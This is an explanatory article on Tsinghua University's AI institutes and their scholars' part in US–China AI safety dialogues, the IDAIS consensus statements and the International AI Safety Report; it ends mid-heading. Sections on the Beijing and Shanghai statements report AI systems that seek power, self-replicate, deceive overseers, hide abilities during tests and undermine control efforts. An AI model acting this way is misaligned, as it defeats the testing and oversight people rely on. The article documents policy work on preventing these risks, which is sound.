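# Tsinghua University's institutes and scholars in international AI safety dialogue

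## The Tsinghua institutes and the people who lead them

Tsinghua University, a public university in Beijing known for science and engineering, employs many of the Chinese academics who meet foreign scientists and officials to discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They come mostly from the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), the Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS) and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). The most prominent are Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both computer scientists; Xue Lan, a public policy scholar; and Fu Ying, a former diplomat. Since 2023, members of this group have signed joint statements with Western researchers, advised on international reports and helped to build China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. In 2026, Xue joined a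 panel on Capitol Hill in Washington.

### Track II dialogue

Many of these meetings are Track II dialogues, which are policy talks between experts who do not officially represent their governments. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers of such meetings, notes that participants may have close contacts in government, but everyone understands that they speak in a personal capacity. In official talks, governments choose the delegates, who speak on instructions and can negotiate commitments. According to the newsletter Pekingnology, the United States and China planned official talks on AI safety for mid-September 2026. They would be the first such talks since Donald Trump returned to the presidency.

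Nobody at a Track II meeting can promise anything for a government. A joint statement commits its signatories to an opinion, but ministries, companies and even the signatories' own universities can ignore it. Guest and colleagues therefore advise organisers to make sure participants know the limits of each other's influence. Otherwise, trust suffers when someone's employer does the opposite of what that person argued for at the meeting. They also recommend that participants treat the meeting as a joint inquiry rather than a negotiation, and that nobody reveal afterwards who said what.

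The benefits of dialogue are less tangible than a treaty. Experts get to know each other and can work out the details of a proposal before officials take it up. A published summary can also show each country that specialists in the other share its worries, which matters because American and Chinese developers might each skip precautions if they believe the other side will not take them. The evidence for these benefits comes largely from older cases. Guest and colleagues judge that international networks of experts "seem to have been helpful" in nuclear arms control, but this is at best an analogy for AI. They also warn that officials may see a dialogue as an unauthorised attempt to influence foreign policy, that participants may lose standing at home for meeting a rival, and that technical discussion may spread knowledge of how to build more powerful systems.

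The word "unofficial" also fits Chinese participants less closely. Guest and colleagues expect people from Chinese institutions to have closer government ties, on average, than their American counterparts, partly because the Chinese state has more influence over universities. Those ties may limit what Chinese participants can say and change how foreigners interpret it. The guide does not treat this as a reason to exclude them. Soviet scientists at the Pugwash Conferences, Cold War meetings on nuclear weapons, also had closer links to their government than the Americans did.

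Such links can be part of the attraction for governments, because former officials cannot sign an agreement but know whom to contact at home. In February 2026 the China-U.S. Senior-level Track Two Dialogue, which covers general relations between the two countries, met in New York. According to CISS's *Da Wei Attends the Third Meeting* (2026), the Chinese delegation included a former deputy governor of China's central bank and a former senior official of the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

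### The dangers and the safety institutes

The AI dialogues deal mainly with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. One concern is misuse, such as using a system to develop a dangerous pathogen or attack a power grid. Another is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. This could result from misalignment, where a system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. A third is "structural" risk, which arises from the way AI changes society as a whole. For example, competition between companies or states could push all of them to release systems too early, even if each would prefer to wait. Guest and colleagues wrote their guide with misalignment in mind because they thought a narrow agenda would make progress easier, but the Tsinghua scholars have taken part in discussions of all these risks.

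An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that studies, and often tests for, dangers from advanced AI. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. By February 2025 ten jurisdictions had launched one, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). The British institute started with a budget of £50 million a year and grew to more than 100 full-time staff. It planned to test, among other things, whether a language model could make it easier for a novice to launch a cyberattack. Canada, France, India and China chose to spread the work over existing organisations. China did this through the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), whose listed address is at Tsinghua. Britain's institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and in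 June 2025 the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### I-AIIG: policy research

Tsinghua approved the creation of I-AIIG as a university-level institution in April 2020, according to I-AIIG's *Overview*. (Qiu Yong, then the university's president, later gave June 2020 as the founding date.) It studies the international governance of AI, meaning the rules, standards and organisations through which countries might manage the technology together. I-AIIG publishes reports and newsletters, holds an annual forum on AI cooperation and governance, and lists Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon and the United Nations Development Programme among its partners. Its stated aims include "intellectual support for China's active engagement" in international AI governance. Qiu went further at a ceremony in December 2020, when he spoke of China "joining in or even leading" that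 governance (AIR, 2021). Foreign visitors to I-AIIG are therefore dealing with academics whose institute has both a national and a scholarly purpose.

Xue Lan is its dean. He is also dean of Schwarzman College, whose master's programme draws about 80 percent of its students from outside China, and he chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. His field is science and technology policy, and he thinks about AI differently from the computer scientists. In a speech that Pekingnology translated in 2026 (*Xue Lan on AI Governance*), he compared today's language models to the engines of early cars. He argued that the car changed society only after roads, driving licences, insurance and traffic law were in place, and that AI likewise needs rules on liability, audits and certification before it can be useful on a large scale. Safety is one part of what he proposed, and much of the speech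 was about how to get AI adopted.

I-AIIG has two vice deans under Xue, Liang Zheng and Xiao Qian. Liang, a professor, often speaks for the institute abroad. In April 2026 he explained China's approach to AI governance at an online conference with a Barcelona institute, according to I-AIIG's *Professor Liang Zheng Delivers Keynote Speech at Online Conference* (2026). Xiao is also deputy director of CISS. Her I-AIIG staff profile, *XIAO Qian*, records that she worked for the foreign ministry from 2003 to 2014, with postings to the embassies in Russia and Britain.

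### AIR: research with industry

AIR opened on 1 December 2020. At the ceremony, Qiu described three "engines" for AI at Tsinghua. The Institute for Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2018, would work on basic theory, I-AIIG on governance and AIR on industry. AIR signed contracts the same day with the computer maker Lenovo, the search company Baidu, the telecom software firm AsiaInfo and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research centre.

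The institute is fairly small. AIR's *Research Team* lists about 20 current researchers, not counting visitors and former staff, whose interests include drug discovery, robotics, healthcare and language models. Some of the work is close to the frontier. According to AIR's newsletter for the second half of 2025, a joint laboratory with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, produced a reinforcement learning method for training language models and an experimental language model in its first year. AIR therefore helps companies build the kind of system that Zhang, its founder, warns about. He knows the technology first-hand as a result, and his institute has a stake in its progress.

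Zhang Ya-Qin (often Ya-Qin Zhang in English) came to Tsinghua after a career at Microsoft and Baidu. He holds a chair in AI science and now has the title of founding dean of AIR. AIR's *Yang Liu* shows that Yang Liu, a specialist in language processing, succeeded him as dean in 2025, although the World Economic Forum's *Ya-Qin Zhang* profile still lists Zhang as dean. Zhang remains active in international discussion. In July 2025 he spoke on AI governance at the AI for Good summit, a United Nations event, and joined a panel on the science of superintelligent AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In November he received the British science minister, Patrick Vallance, at Tsinghua, where the main exhibit was a simulated hospital in which AI doctors treat AI patients.

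### IIIS and the College of AI: computer science

Andrew Chi-Chih Yao won the 2000 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and is the only Turing laureate in China. He joined Tsinghua in 2004 and the next year started the "Yao Class", an elite undergraduate programme in computer science. IIIS followed in January 2011 and works on computer science, quantum information and AI. According to IIIS, by January 2024 it had produced more than 600 bachelor's graduates, 167 PhDs and 85 master's graduates. More than 60 of its alumni teach at what it calls "top international universities", and others have become entrepreneurs. IIIS says its faculty includes more than 30 "high-level overseas talents".

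In April 2024 Tsinghua added a College of AI, also under Yao. The college says its task is to research the foundations and computing architecture of AI and train top specialists. Yao is dean of both, according to the South China Morning Post's *Andrew Yao* profile, and also heads the separate Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which bears his given name.

IIIS's summary of its work does not mention AI safety, and Yao's part in the dialogues rests on his personal standing. Singer and colleagues count him among the most outspoken Chinese voices on severe AI risks. He is one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of scientists' meetings that began in October 2023. His standing also gives him influence with students and former students, some of whom now run AI companies, though it is hard to tell how far they share his fears.

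### CISS: security policy

Tsinghua founded CISS on 7 November 2018, so it is older than I-AIIG and AIR. CISS is a think tank on international security that describes its purpose as service to "China's foreign policy and national security endeavors". AI is one of several subjects it covers. CISS reported holding two seminars in the last days of October 2026, one on American and European strategy in the Indo-Pacific and the other on AI and biosecurity. Its programme on AI and international security conducts Track II talks with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington.

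CISS lists 15 resident researchers, four of whom are doctoral students or fellows, and eight office staff. A deputy secretary of the university's Communist Party committee heads the management committee.

It is not entirely clear from outside who runs CISS. Fu Ying is its founding chairperson, according to CISS's *FU Ying*. She was ambassador to Australia and to Britain and then a vice minister of foreign affairs until 2013. The staff list gives Da Wei, a professor of international relations, as director and does not include Fu. Yet CISS's *Events* page called her director in October 2026, when she led the Chinese delegation to a conference on the Arctic in Iceland. Da probably manages the centre while Fu remains its most senior representative abroad. She brings knowledge of how governments negotiate and what Chinese officials will accept to the AI dialogues, and does not claim to settle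 technical questions.

### Shared posts

The same people appear in several of these formally separate institutes. According to I-AIIG's *Academic Committee* page, Yao chairs the committee, and its members include Zhang and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has long warned about loss of control over AI. The heads of Tsinghua's computer science and industry institutes thus had formal ties to its policy institute, as did one of their best-known foreign partners. Academic committees vary in how much work they do, so the shared membership is better evidence that these people know each other than that they run the institutes together.

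I-AIIG and CISS are more closely linked, because Xiao Qian holds a senior post in each. She also began working for the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature in 2015, when Fu chaired it. Xue is one of eleven senior scholars whom CISS lists separately from its staff. According to AIR, Zhang described I-AIIG in a December 2020 talk as an institute under both Fu and Xue, though Xue is now the only dean.

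A foreign organiser who is introduced to one institute is often introduced to the rest, which is convenient. But a position shared by I-AIIG and CISS is weak evidence of a wider Chinese consensus, because the same few people may have helped form it at both.

Zeng Yi, who often appears beside the Tsinghua group at international meetings and in lists of Chinese experts on AI risk, is not at Tsinghua. He is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national research academy, and directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The affiliations are easy to confuse because Yao is an academician of the same academy, which is an honour rather than a job.

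## The International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2023 to 2026

Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023 with two computer scientists from North America, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, won the Turing Award for helping to develop deep learning, the method behind today's language models. The dialogues have taken place five times, at Ditchley Park near Oxford and then in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Each time, participants signed a joint statement about what governments and AI developers should do.

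### Founders and organisers

The founders wanted scientists from competing countries to reach a common view of the risks from advanced AI and pass it on to governments. According to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), they hoped to lay the groundwork for cooperation to prevent worst-case outcomes, including human extinction. The scientists met from 18 to 20 October and published their statement at the end of the month, just before the government summit at Bletchley Park. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* wrongly places the scientists' meeting at Bletchley.

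FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, organised the first meeting with the Ditchley Foundation and Russell's research centre at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who helped develop that meeting, then founded the Safe AI Forum, which has run every meeting since. The Forum began as a FAR.AI project and is now a separate non-profit. FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* dates the split to the second half of 2024, but FAR.AI did not announce that it was complete until May 2025, in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*. Heide also co-wrote the 2023 guide to AI safety dialogues by Guest and colleagues, so some of the guide's advice comes from someone who runs such meetings.

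The Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Company staff still take part. The signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* include Sam Bowman of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, as well as people from the Chinese developers Zhipu AI, ByteDance and StepFun.

Two of the four founders work at Tsinghua, and Yao in particular has been actively involved. His Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute co-hosted the 2025 meeting. In March 2026, a month before the London meeting, Heide led a Safe AI Forum delegation to Tsinghua's College of AI, where it held a seminar on AI safety with the college's experts and talked with Yao. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes the subject only as "key AI safety issues", so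 it is unclear whether the two sides prepared any of the London text there.

### How a meeting works

At each dialogue, a few dozen invited computer scientists and governance experts meet for two to four days. In Beijing, they spent the first day comparing research plans and possible forms of regulation and agreeing on a statement, which they presented to Chinese officials and company heads on the second day. The Venice meeting followed a similar plan, with policymakers joining after the scientists had worked out their proposals. Its sessions covered topics such as verification and the role of AI safety institutes.

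People sign as individuals, though the lists of signatories usually give their posts. Not everyone who attends signs. AIR reported that more than 20 experts attended the first meeting and that only some signed. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the 2025 meeting that his laboratory co-hosted, but his name is not on the list.

| Meeting | Partners of the organiser | Tsinghua signatories |
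|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, 18–20 October 2023 | CHAI, Ditchley Foundation | Yao, Zhang |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | Beijing Academy of AI | Yao, Zhang, Xue Lan, Fu Ying |
| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | Yao, Xue, Fu, He Tianxing, Tang Jie |
| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Yao, Zhang, Xue, Fu, Xu Wei, He Tianxing |
| London, 17–19 April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Yao, Zhang |

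The names for the first four meetings come from the official lists. Fu is listed without a post, but she is counted here as a Tsinghua signatory because she founded CISS. For London, the table shows the two Tsinghua scholars whom IIIS names as signatories, though others may have signed too. Xu Wei is vice dean of IIIS, and He Tianxing is an assistant professor there. Tang Jie is a Tsinghua professor and chief scientist of Zhipu AI.

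It is unclear whether Zhang signed in Venice. He attended, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), but the official list of signatories does not include him. FAR.AI's page labels him a signatory, but its labels are not reliable. It also labels McGurk a signatory at Ditchley, and the original Ditchley list does not include McGurk.

Yao and Zhang were the only Tsinghua signatories at first. In Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, the Tsinghua signatories also included Xue and Fu, who know how policy and diplomacy work. Their knowledge suited the series, whose organisers had begun to present its statements to officials in person.

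### Ditchley Park: registration, audits and shutdown

The first signatories declared that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They expected people to misuse frontier systems in the near term and saw a serious risk that later systems would escape human control. They added that even systems that work as intended could destabilise existing institutions.

CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) reproduced the signatories' proposals in English and Chinese. The proposals were mainly for national governments, which would register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and modified versions. Governments would also monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require independent audits of frontier developers. Developers of the most advanced models would have to satisfy regulators,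 both during training and before release, that their systems would not cross certain red lines. Any system that did cross one would have to be shut down immediately, along with every copy. The signatories also wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

Much of this was specific, but the signatories did not say what the red lines were. They also did not explain how anyone could shut down every copy of a model that thousands of people had already downloaded, a problem that came up again in London.

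The founders' comments in the press release differed in tone. Yao spoke of working together "as a global community", and Zhang called for heavy investment in safety research. Bengio wanted developers to demonstrate that a system is safe before they train or deploy it, and Russell said that developers who could not do so should not build it. All four signed the same demands, so the difference may be one of style, but the Chinese founders' comments sounded more cautious than those demands.

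### Beijing: five red lines

In March 2024 the participants defined the red lines. Twenty-four people signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which contains five:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** No system should be able to replicate or upgrade itself unless people explicitly approve this and help with it. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability also counts.
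- **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Assisting weapon development.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
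- **Deception.** No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it is likely, or able, to cross any of the other lines.

The line on power seeking is about what a system does, while those on replication, cyberattacks and deception are about what it is able to do. A tester can try to measure an ability before release, but a tendency to seek power may show only in particular circumstances. Nobody can test whether a system increases its influence "unduly", or helps a weapon designer "substantially", until someone defines how to measure these terms. The signatories asked researchers to develop such measures before there was a meaningful risk that a system would cross a line.

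They also described how governments might enforce the lines. Each country would register models and training runs above thresholds of capability or computing power, and would align its rules with a global standard. An international audit would check those rules, and access to global markets would depend on the result. Developers would carry the burden of proof, which they could meet with rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

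The market penalty was the most forceful part of the plan and the hardest to imagine in practice, because the United States and China would both have to let outsiders judge their domestic laws and then block products from any country whose laws fell short.

In English the text is titled as a statement on red lines, but its Chinese title translates as "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus", as Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, notes in *AI Safety in China #13*. Concordia AI was most struck by two signatories, Zhipu AI's chief executive, Zhang Peng, and ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang, because neither had previously expressed major concerns about frontier risks.

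### Venice: preparing for emergencies and proving safety

Six months later, the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, hosted the third meeting at the Casa dei Tre Oci in Venice. The participants discussed how to enforce the Beijing red lines. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), they asked states to treat safety as an area of cooperation separate from their competition over AI capabilities. A global public good benefits every country, whichever one pays for it. The Ditchley signatories had already used the phrase, but the Venice participants based three proposals on it.

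The proposal on emergency preparedness called for each state to set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents. An international body would bring these authorities together and make sure every country adopted a minimum set of measures. These included registration of models, disclosure of information about them, and tripwires, which are warning signs agreed in advance that set off a response. The authorities would also draw up a global contingency plan for a catastrophe. The proposal was more modest than a treaty on what companies may build, which the signatories left for the longer term.

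The safety assurance framework dealt with individual models. Regulators would set early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model might be close to crossing a red line. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing, while developers of models above them would have to submit a "safety case", an analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors would have access to the developer's staff, systems and records, and states could forbid further training or release until outside experts had approved the case. Monitoring would continue after release, since a system may behave differently once it interacts with many users and with other AI systems.

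Engineers in other safety-critical industries routinely write safety cases. The signatories admitted that the science needed to control advanced AI did not yet exist, and that testing gives only a "coarse-grained" understanding of a model. A strict regulator who applied their standard then might have had to stop every model above the threshold. The signatories did not say whether they would accept that result.

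The remaining proposal was for independent research on safety and verification, which means checking a developer's or state's claims without relying on its word. States and philanthropists would pay for this through global funds, which would grow to a significant fraction of world spending on AI research. Possible methods included outside audits, software that records how a developer trained a model, and mechanisms built into AI chips. Governments would first use these to check companies and might later use them to check each other, for example when a state declares a large training run. Without a way to verify it, an American or Chinese promise to hold back would depend on trust that the two governments do not have.

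### Shanghai: systems that deceive

The fourth meeting ended on 25 July 2025, the day before the World AI Conference (WAIC) opened in the same city. The meeting dealt with deception, the subject of the last Beijing red line.

Deception by AI systems threatens most of the measures the earlier signatories had asked for. Registration thresholds, safety cases and audits all depend on finding out what a system can do and how it tends to behave. If a system can recognise a test and hide its abilities, a good result may be very weak evidence that it is safe.

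The Shanghai participants wrote that some current systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and supported the claim with examples and case studies. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, earlier statements had treated such dangers as largely in the future. The participants did not claim that people had already lost control of a system, and still described escape from human control as something more advanced systems might achieve.

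They made three demands. First, developers should have to show that their systems are safe through rigorous evaluation, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), and monitoring before and after release. Gelonghui's *WAIC 2025*, an article on a Chinese investment site, adds that this would include third-party assessments, mandatory risk disclosure and a means of switching the system off at any time. Second, states should agree on global red lines for behaviour that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards. Third, researchers should develop systems that are "safe by design", so that safety does not depend on filters added to a finished model.

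The demand for safe design addresses deception most directly, because it does not rely only on catching a dishonest system in a test. It is also the furthest from a rule a government could enforce. IDAIS's published summary describes a research aim, without a date or a method.

Two of the 32 signatories, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank that advises on AI policy and helps set technical standards. The statement therefore had support from people close to Chinese regulation as well as from university scientists.

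### London: cyberattacks within a year

The London meeting took place at the Royal Society. On its opening day, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*, reported Bengio's view that new models such as Anthropic's Mythos showed an urgent need for international institutions. The participants recommended that states recognise AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat and commit to preventing them. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the full text and the official Chinese translation.

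The signatories' main forecast was that within a year "non-state actors with minimal capacity", including criminal groups, terrorists and lone individuals, would gain access to some cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. The argument is that some frontier systems can already do in hours coding work that takes expert teams weeks, and can find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. An attacker who once needed a skilled team may soon need only access to such a system, and can use it against many targets at once. More people can therefore cause harm, and each can cause more. The signatories thought some damage was now likely, but that urgent work could still prevent damage on the scale of a whole society.

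The year ends in April 2027. A dated forecast is more useful than a general warning because people can check whether it came true, but this one will be hard to judge. The signatories did not list the state-level capabilities they meant or say how little skill counts as "minimal capacity". They also predicted that such people would gain access to the capabilities, which could happen without a major attack.

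#### Legally binding thresholds for release

The signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of cyberattack capability that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. During the delay, trusted defenders would get early access to the model and repair the weaknesses it finds before attackers can use the model. The developer could then release it publicly. The scheme does not require anyone to block a release permanently.

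The thresholds would be part of a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". This would close a gap in voluntary commitments, which a company can drop when a competitor moves ahead. But the signatories did not say who would be party to the compact. An agreement between one government and its own companies would be easier to reach but would do little about a dangerous model from another country. A compact between the United States and China would cover the leading developers in both countries, but the two governments would have to agree on the thresholds and how to test for them.

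Other recommendations were closer to ordinary security work. The signatories said that governments should strengthen hospitals, power grids and other critical infrastructure, and that the leading AI countries should each be able to test frontier models for themselves. They said developers should verify the identity of people who use the most dangerous functions. They also wanted countries to share information about AI-enabled attacks, and welcomed cooperation with Interpol.

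#### The problem of open weights

A delay matters most for open-weight models, because their release cannot be undone. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can check who uses it, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Once the weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, explains that users can also retrain the model to get around its safeguards. It compared the European Union, the United States, China and Britain and found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a developer should release an advanced model openly.

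The London signatories recommended different measures against biological misuse for closed and open models. Developers of closed models should restrict access to verified users, monitor for abuse and train the models to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers should work on removing the most dangerous biological material from the training data of open-weight models, so that the models never learn it. The signatories called this one of the few measures available and said it would slow the spread of such knowledge but would not be a lasting solution. They also wanted companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders, which would help regardless of which model a customer had used.

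These recommendations would affect Chinese developers more than most of their American competitors. DeepSeek, Zhipu and several other Chinese companies publish the weights of leading models, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer their strongest models only as a service. A threshold might delay a closed developer's release by a few months. An open-weight developer would have to decide whether the model was safe to release permanently, and might give up the open version, losing the wide use and goodwill that open release brings.

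Yao and Zhang signed this text, although it could restrict a business model common in their own country. Other Chinese signatories of IDAIS statements have defended open release. At a roundtable in March 2024, according to Concordia AI, Xue supported open-source development but called for a global mechanism to prevent and control risks. Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, argued there that open models are easier for outsiders to inspect, but wanted every future model to pass a safety certification. The London approach is compatible with both positions as long as most models fall below the thresholds, but will conflict with them when a leading Chinese open-weight model exceeds one.

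### From red lines to release rules

The demands became more specific over the five meetings, most clearly on testing. At Ditchley, participants wanted developers to show regulators that a system would stay within red lines, but nobody had defined those lines. The Beijing signatories defined them, and those in Venice added thresholds, safety cases and audits. In London, participants named a particular danger, estimated when it would arrive, and proposed different precautions for open and closed models. A ministry could assign much of the London list, but not a ban on "power seeking", to existing cybersecurity and health agencies.

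But the signatories also dropped several of their boldest ideas. The phrase "red line" appears in all four earlier statements but not in the London text. The London participants wrote that some systems could now carry out offensive operations that once took specialists weeks. This is close to the Beijing red line on cyberattacks, yet they did not discuss whether any system had crossed it. They also left out the international audit, the market penalty and the demand that developers spend a third of their research budgets on safety.

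The change of subject probably explains part of this. With serious harm forecast within a year, it made sense to ask for measures that governments could start immediately. Criminals and terrorists also threaten both the United States and China, so officials can cooperate against them without accusing each other. The London signatories said the two countries had a particular responsibility to coordinate, whereas the Ditchley text had referred only to "leading AI nations". They did not ask either country to limit its own use of AI in cyberattacks. The London text treats loss of control, the main worry in Shanghai nine months earlier, mostly as a future danger.

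### Whether the statements matter if they bind nobody

None of the five statements has legal force. Concordia AI pointed out that the Beijing text contained no binding requirements, so the signatures of Zhang Peng and Li Hang did not commit Zhipu or ByteDance to any concrete safety measure. The call in London for a legal compact is also a voluntary recommendation.

The signatories do not always press for the full demands themselves, so a signature is weak evidence of what a person will argue for at home. Both the Ditchley and Beijing statements set the share of research spending for safety at one third. Later in March 2024, Zhang Hongjiang, who had signed both, publicly supported a minimum of 10 or 15 percent. Zhang Ya-Qin also favoured a minimum share, which Concordia AI noted was below a third as well. They may have thought a lower share more realistic, or the one-third figure may have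 been a compromise with other participants.

Defenders of the dialogues reply that the statements were never meant to bind anyone. Concordia AI thought that the Beijing text could give governments a basis for agreeing on red lines and writing the tests and standards to go with them. Diplomats who start from a text that respected scientists in both countries have signed can spend less time arguing about whether a danger is real. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, cites the Ditchley and Beijing statements, although a citation does not show that any negotiator has used them.

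After the Venice dialogue, Zhang Ya-Qin said in FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a reference for policies and regulations. He is well placed to know, but he is also a founder of the series and did not name a policy. A policy clause that officials had taken from one of the statements would be stronger evidence.

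Officials have heard the proposals. In Beijing, senior Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). That is the organisers' description, and it does not identify the officials. Former Irish president Mary Robinson and Kwok-Yan Lam, the head of Singapore's AI safety institute, joined the Venice meeting and signed its statement. Lam had also signed in Beijing.

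The Shanghai participants again presented their text to senior Chinese officials. During the dialogue, on 24 July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award and Nobel Prize winner who signed the Shanghai statement, met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) described the visitors as experts attending WAIC. According to Concordia AI, Yao also attended the meeting, and Chen is one of the 24 members of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body. Chen spoke about combining development with safety. The official summary does not specify which dangers they discussed, so the meeting shows that the scientists could reach a very senior official, but not that he agreed with the statement.

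Agreed wording must also match in both languages, and the London text does not match everywhere. The English version has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake", while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. That is probably a slip, but a difference in the definition of non-state actors could matter. The English version defines them as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities, and the Chinese version as people who act without a government's authorisation. A private hacker working for a state would count only under the English definition, and negotiators would have to settle that difference before they could use the text.

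The vocabulary of the IDAIS statements has spread, at least among researchers. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks, with red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers including cyberattacks, self-replication and deception. The laboratory then tested 18 models against it. Both organisations have people who signed IDAIS statements. The framework put ideas from the statements into a form engineers could measure, though the dialogues were probably one influence among several, since developers elsewhere use similar frameworks.

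The evidence is thinner for governments. At the 2026 WAIC, President Xi Jinping called for better measures to "forestall loss of control", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American research institute. The phrase resembles the scientists' language but is too common to trace to them. A month after the London meeting, Xi and Donald Trump agreed in Beijing to start official talks on AI, according to Xiao's *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026). No public evidence connects that decision with the statement. If the talks cover open-weight models or cyberattacks by criminals, however, the delegates will have a list of measures that leading scientists from both countries have already signed.

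## International reports, joint papers and public statements

Tsinghua scholars have also advised on an international scientific report, helped write joint papers and signed public appeals from Western non-profits. These activities involve different commitments. An adviser comments on other people's text, and they may ignore the comments. A co-author shares responsibility for the argument. A signatory usually endorses a text that others have finished, and it may be only a sentence long.

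The catalogue entry for *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and many other advisers and government nominees as authors alongside the people who wrote the text. A search for Yao's publications may therefore return a report that he reviewed but did not write.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit asked for a report bringing together the scientific evidence on advanced AI. Bengio chairs it. An interim edition came out in May 2024, shortly before the next summit, in Seoul. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

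According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), more than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. They sent early drafts to outside specialists, then sent a combined draft to a panel of government nominees, a group of senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, supplied the secretariat, but the writers had full discretion over the content and decided which comments to use.

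Of the 24 senior advisers, only Yao and Zhang are from a Chinese institution. They had the same role in the interim and first full editions. Senior advisers are prominent researchers who review the combined draft but cannot veto it, so the report's conclusions are a poor guide to what Yao or Zhang thinks. Under the report's disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any adviser, or even of Bengio. The advisers disagree with each other. Hinton and Russell, who both warn of human extinction, serve alongside Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who expects AI to change society gradually, as earlier technologies did.

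The report also does not recommend policies. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. They do not say which risk governments should take. The IDAIS statements that Yao and Zhang signed are less neutral and call for action before the evidence is complete.

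#### Who represented China

Governments nominate the members of the *International AI Safety Report*'s Expert Advisory Panel, who advise Bengio on the content and promote the findings in their own countries. A British government notice, last updated in July 2025, lists China's nominee as Zeng Yi, an academic from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, not Tsinghua. Several other governments nominated officials. Britain chose the chief scientific adviser in its technology department, and the United States chose a lawyer from the Department of Commerce.

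The 2026 edition lists China, but not the United States, among the countries with nominees on the panel. The Commerce Department lawyer is also missing from the catalogue's list of authors, which includes Zeng.

The writing team included nobody from Tsinghua, and its only member from a Chinese organisation was Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reviewed the draft, but no Chinese developer did. Yao and Zhang therefore account for a large part of the visible Chinese contribution, though they are only two of the more than 100 experts who took part.

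#### How the editions differ

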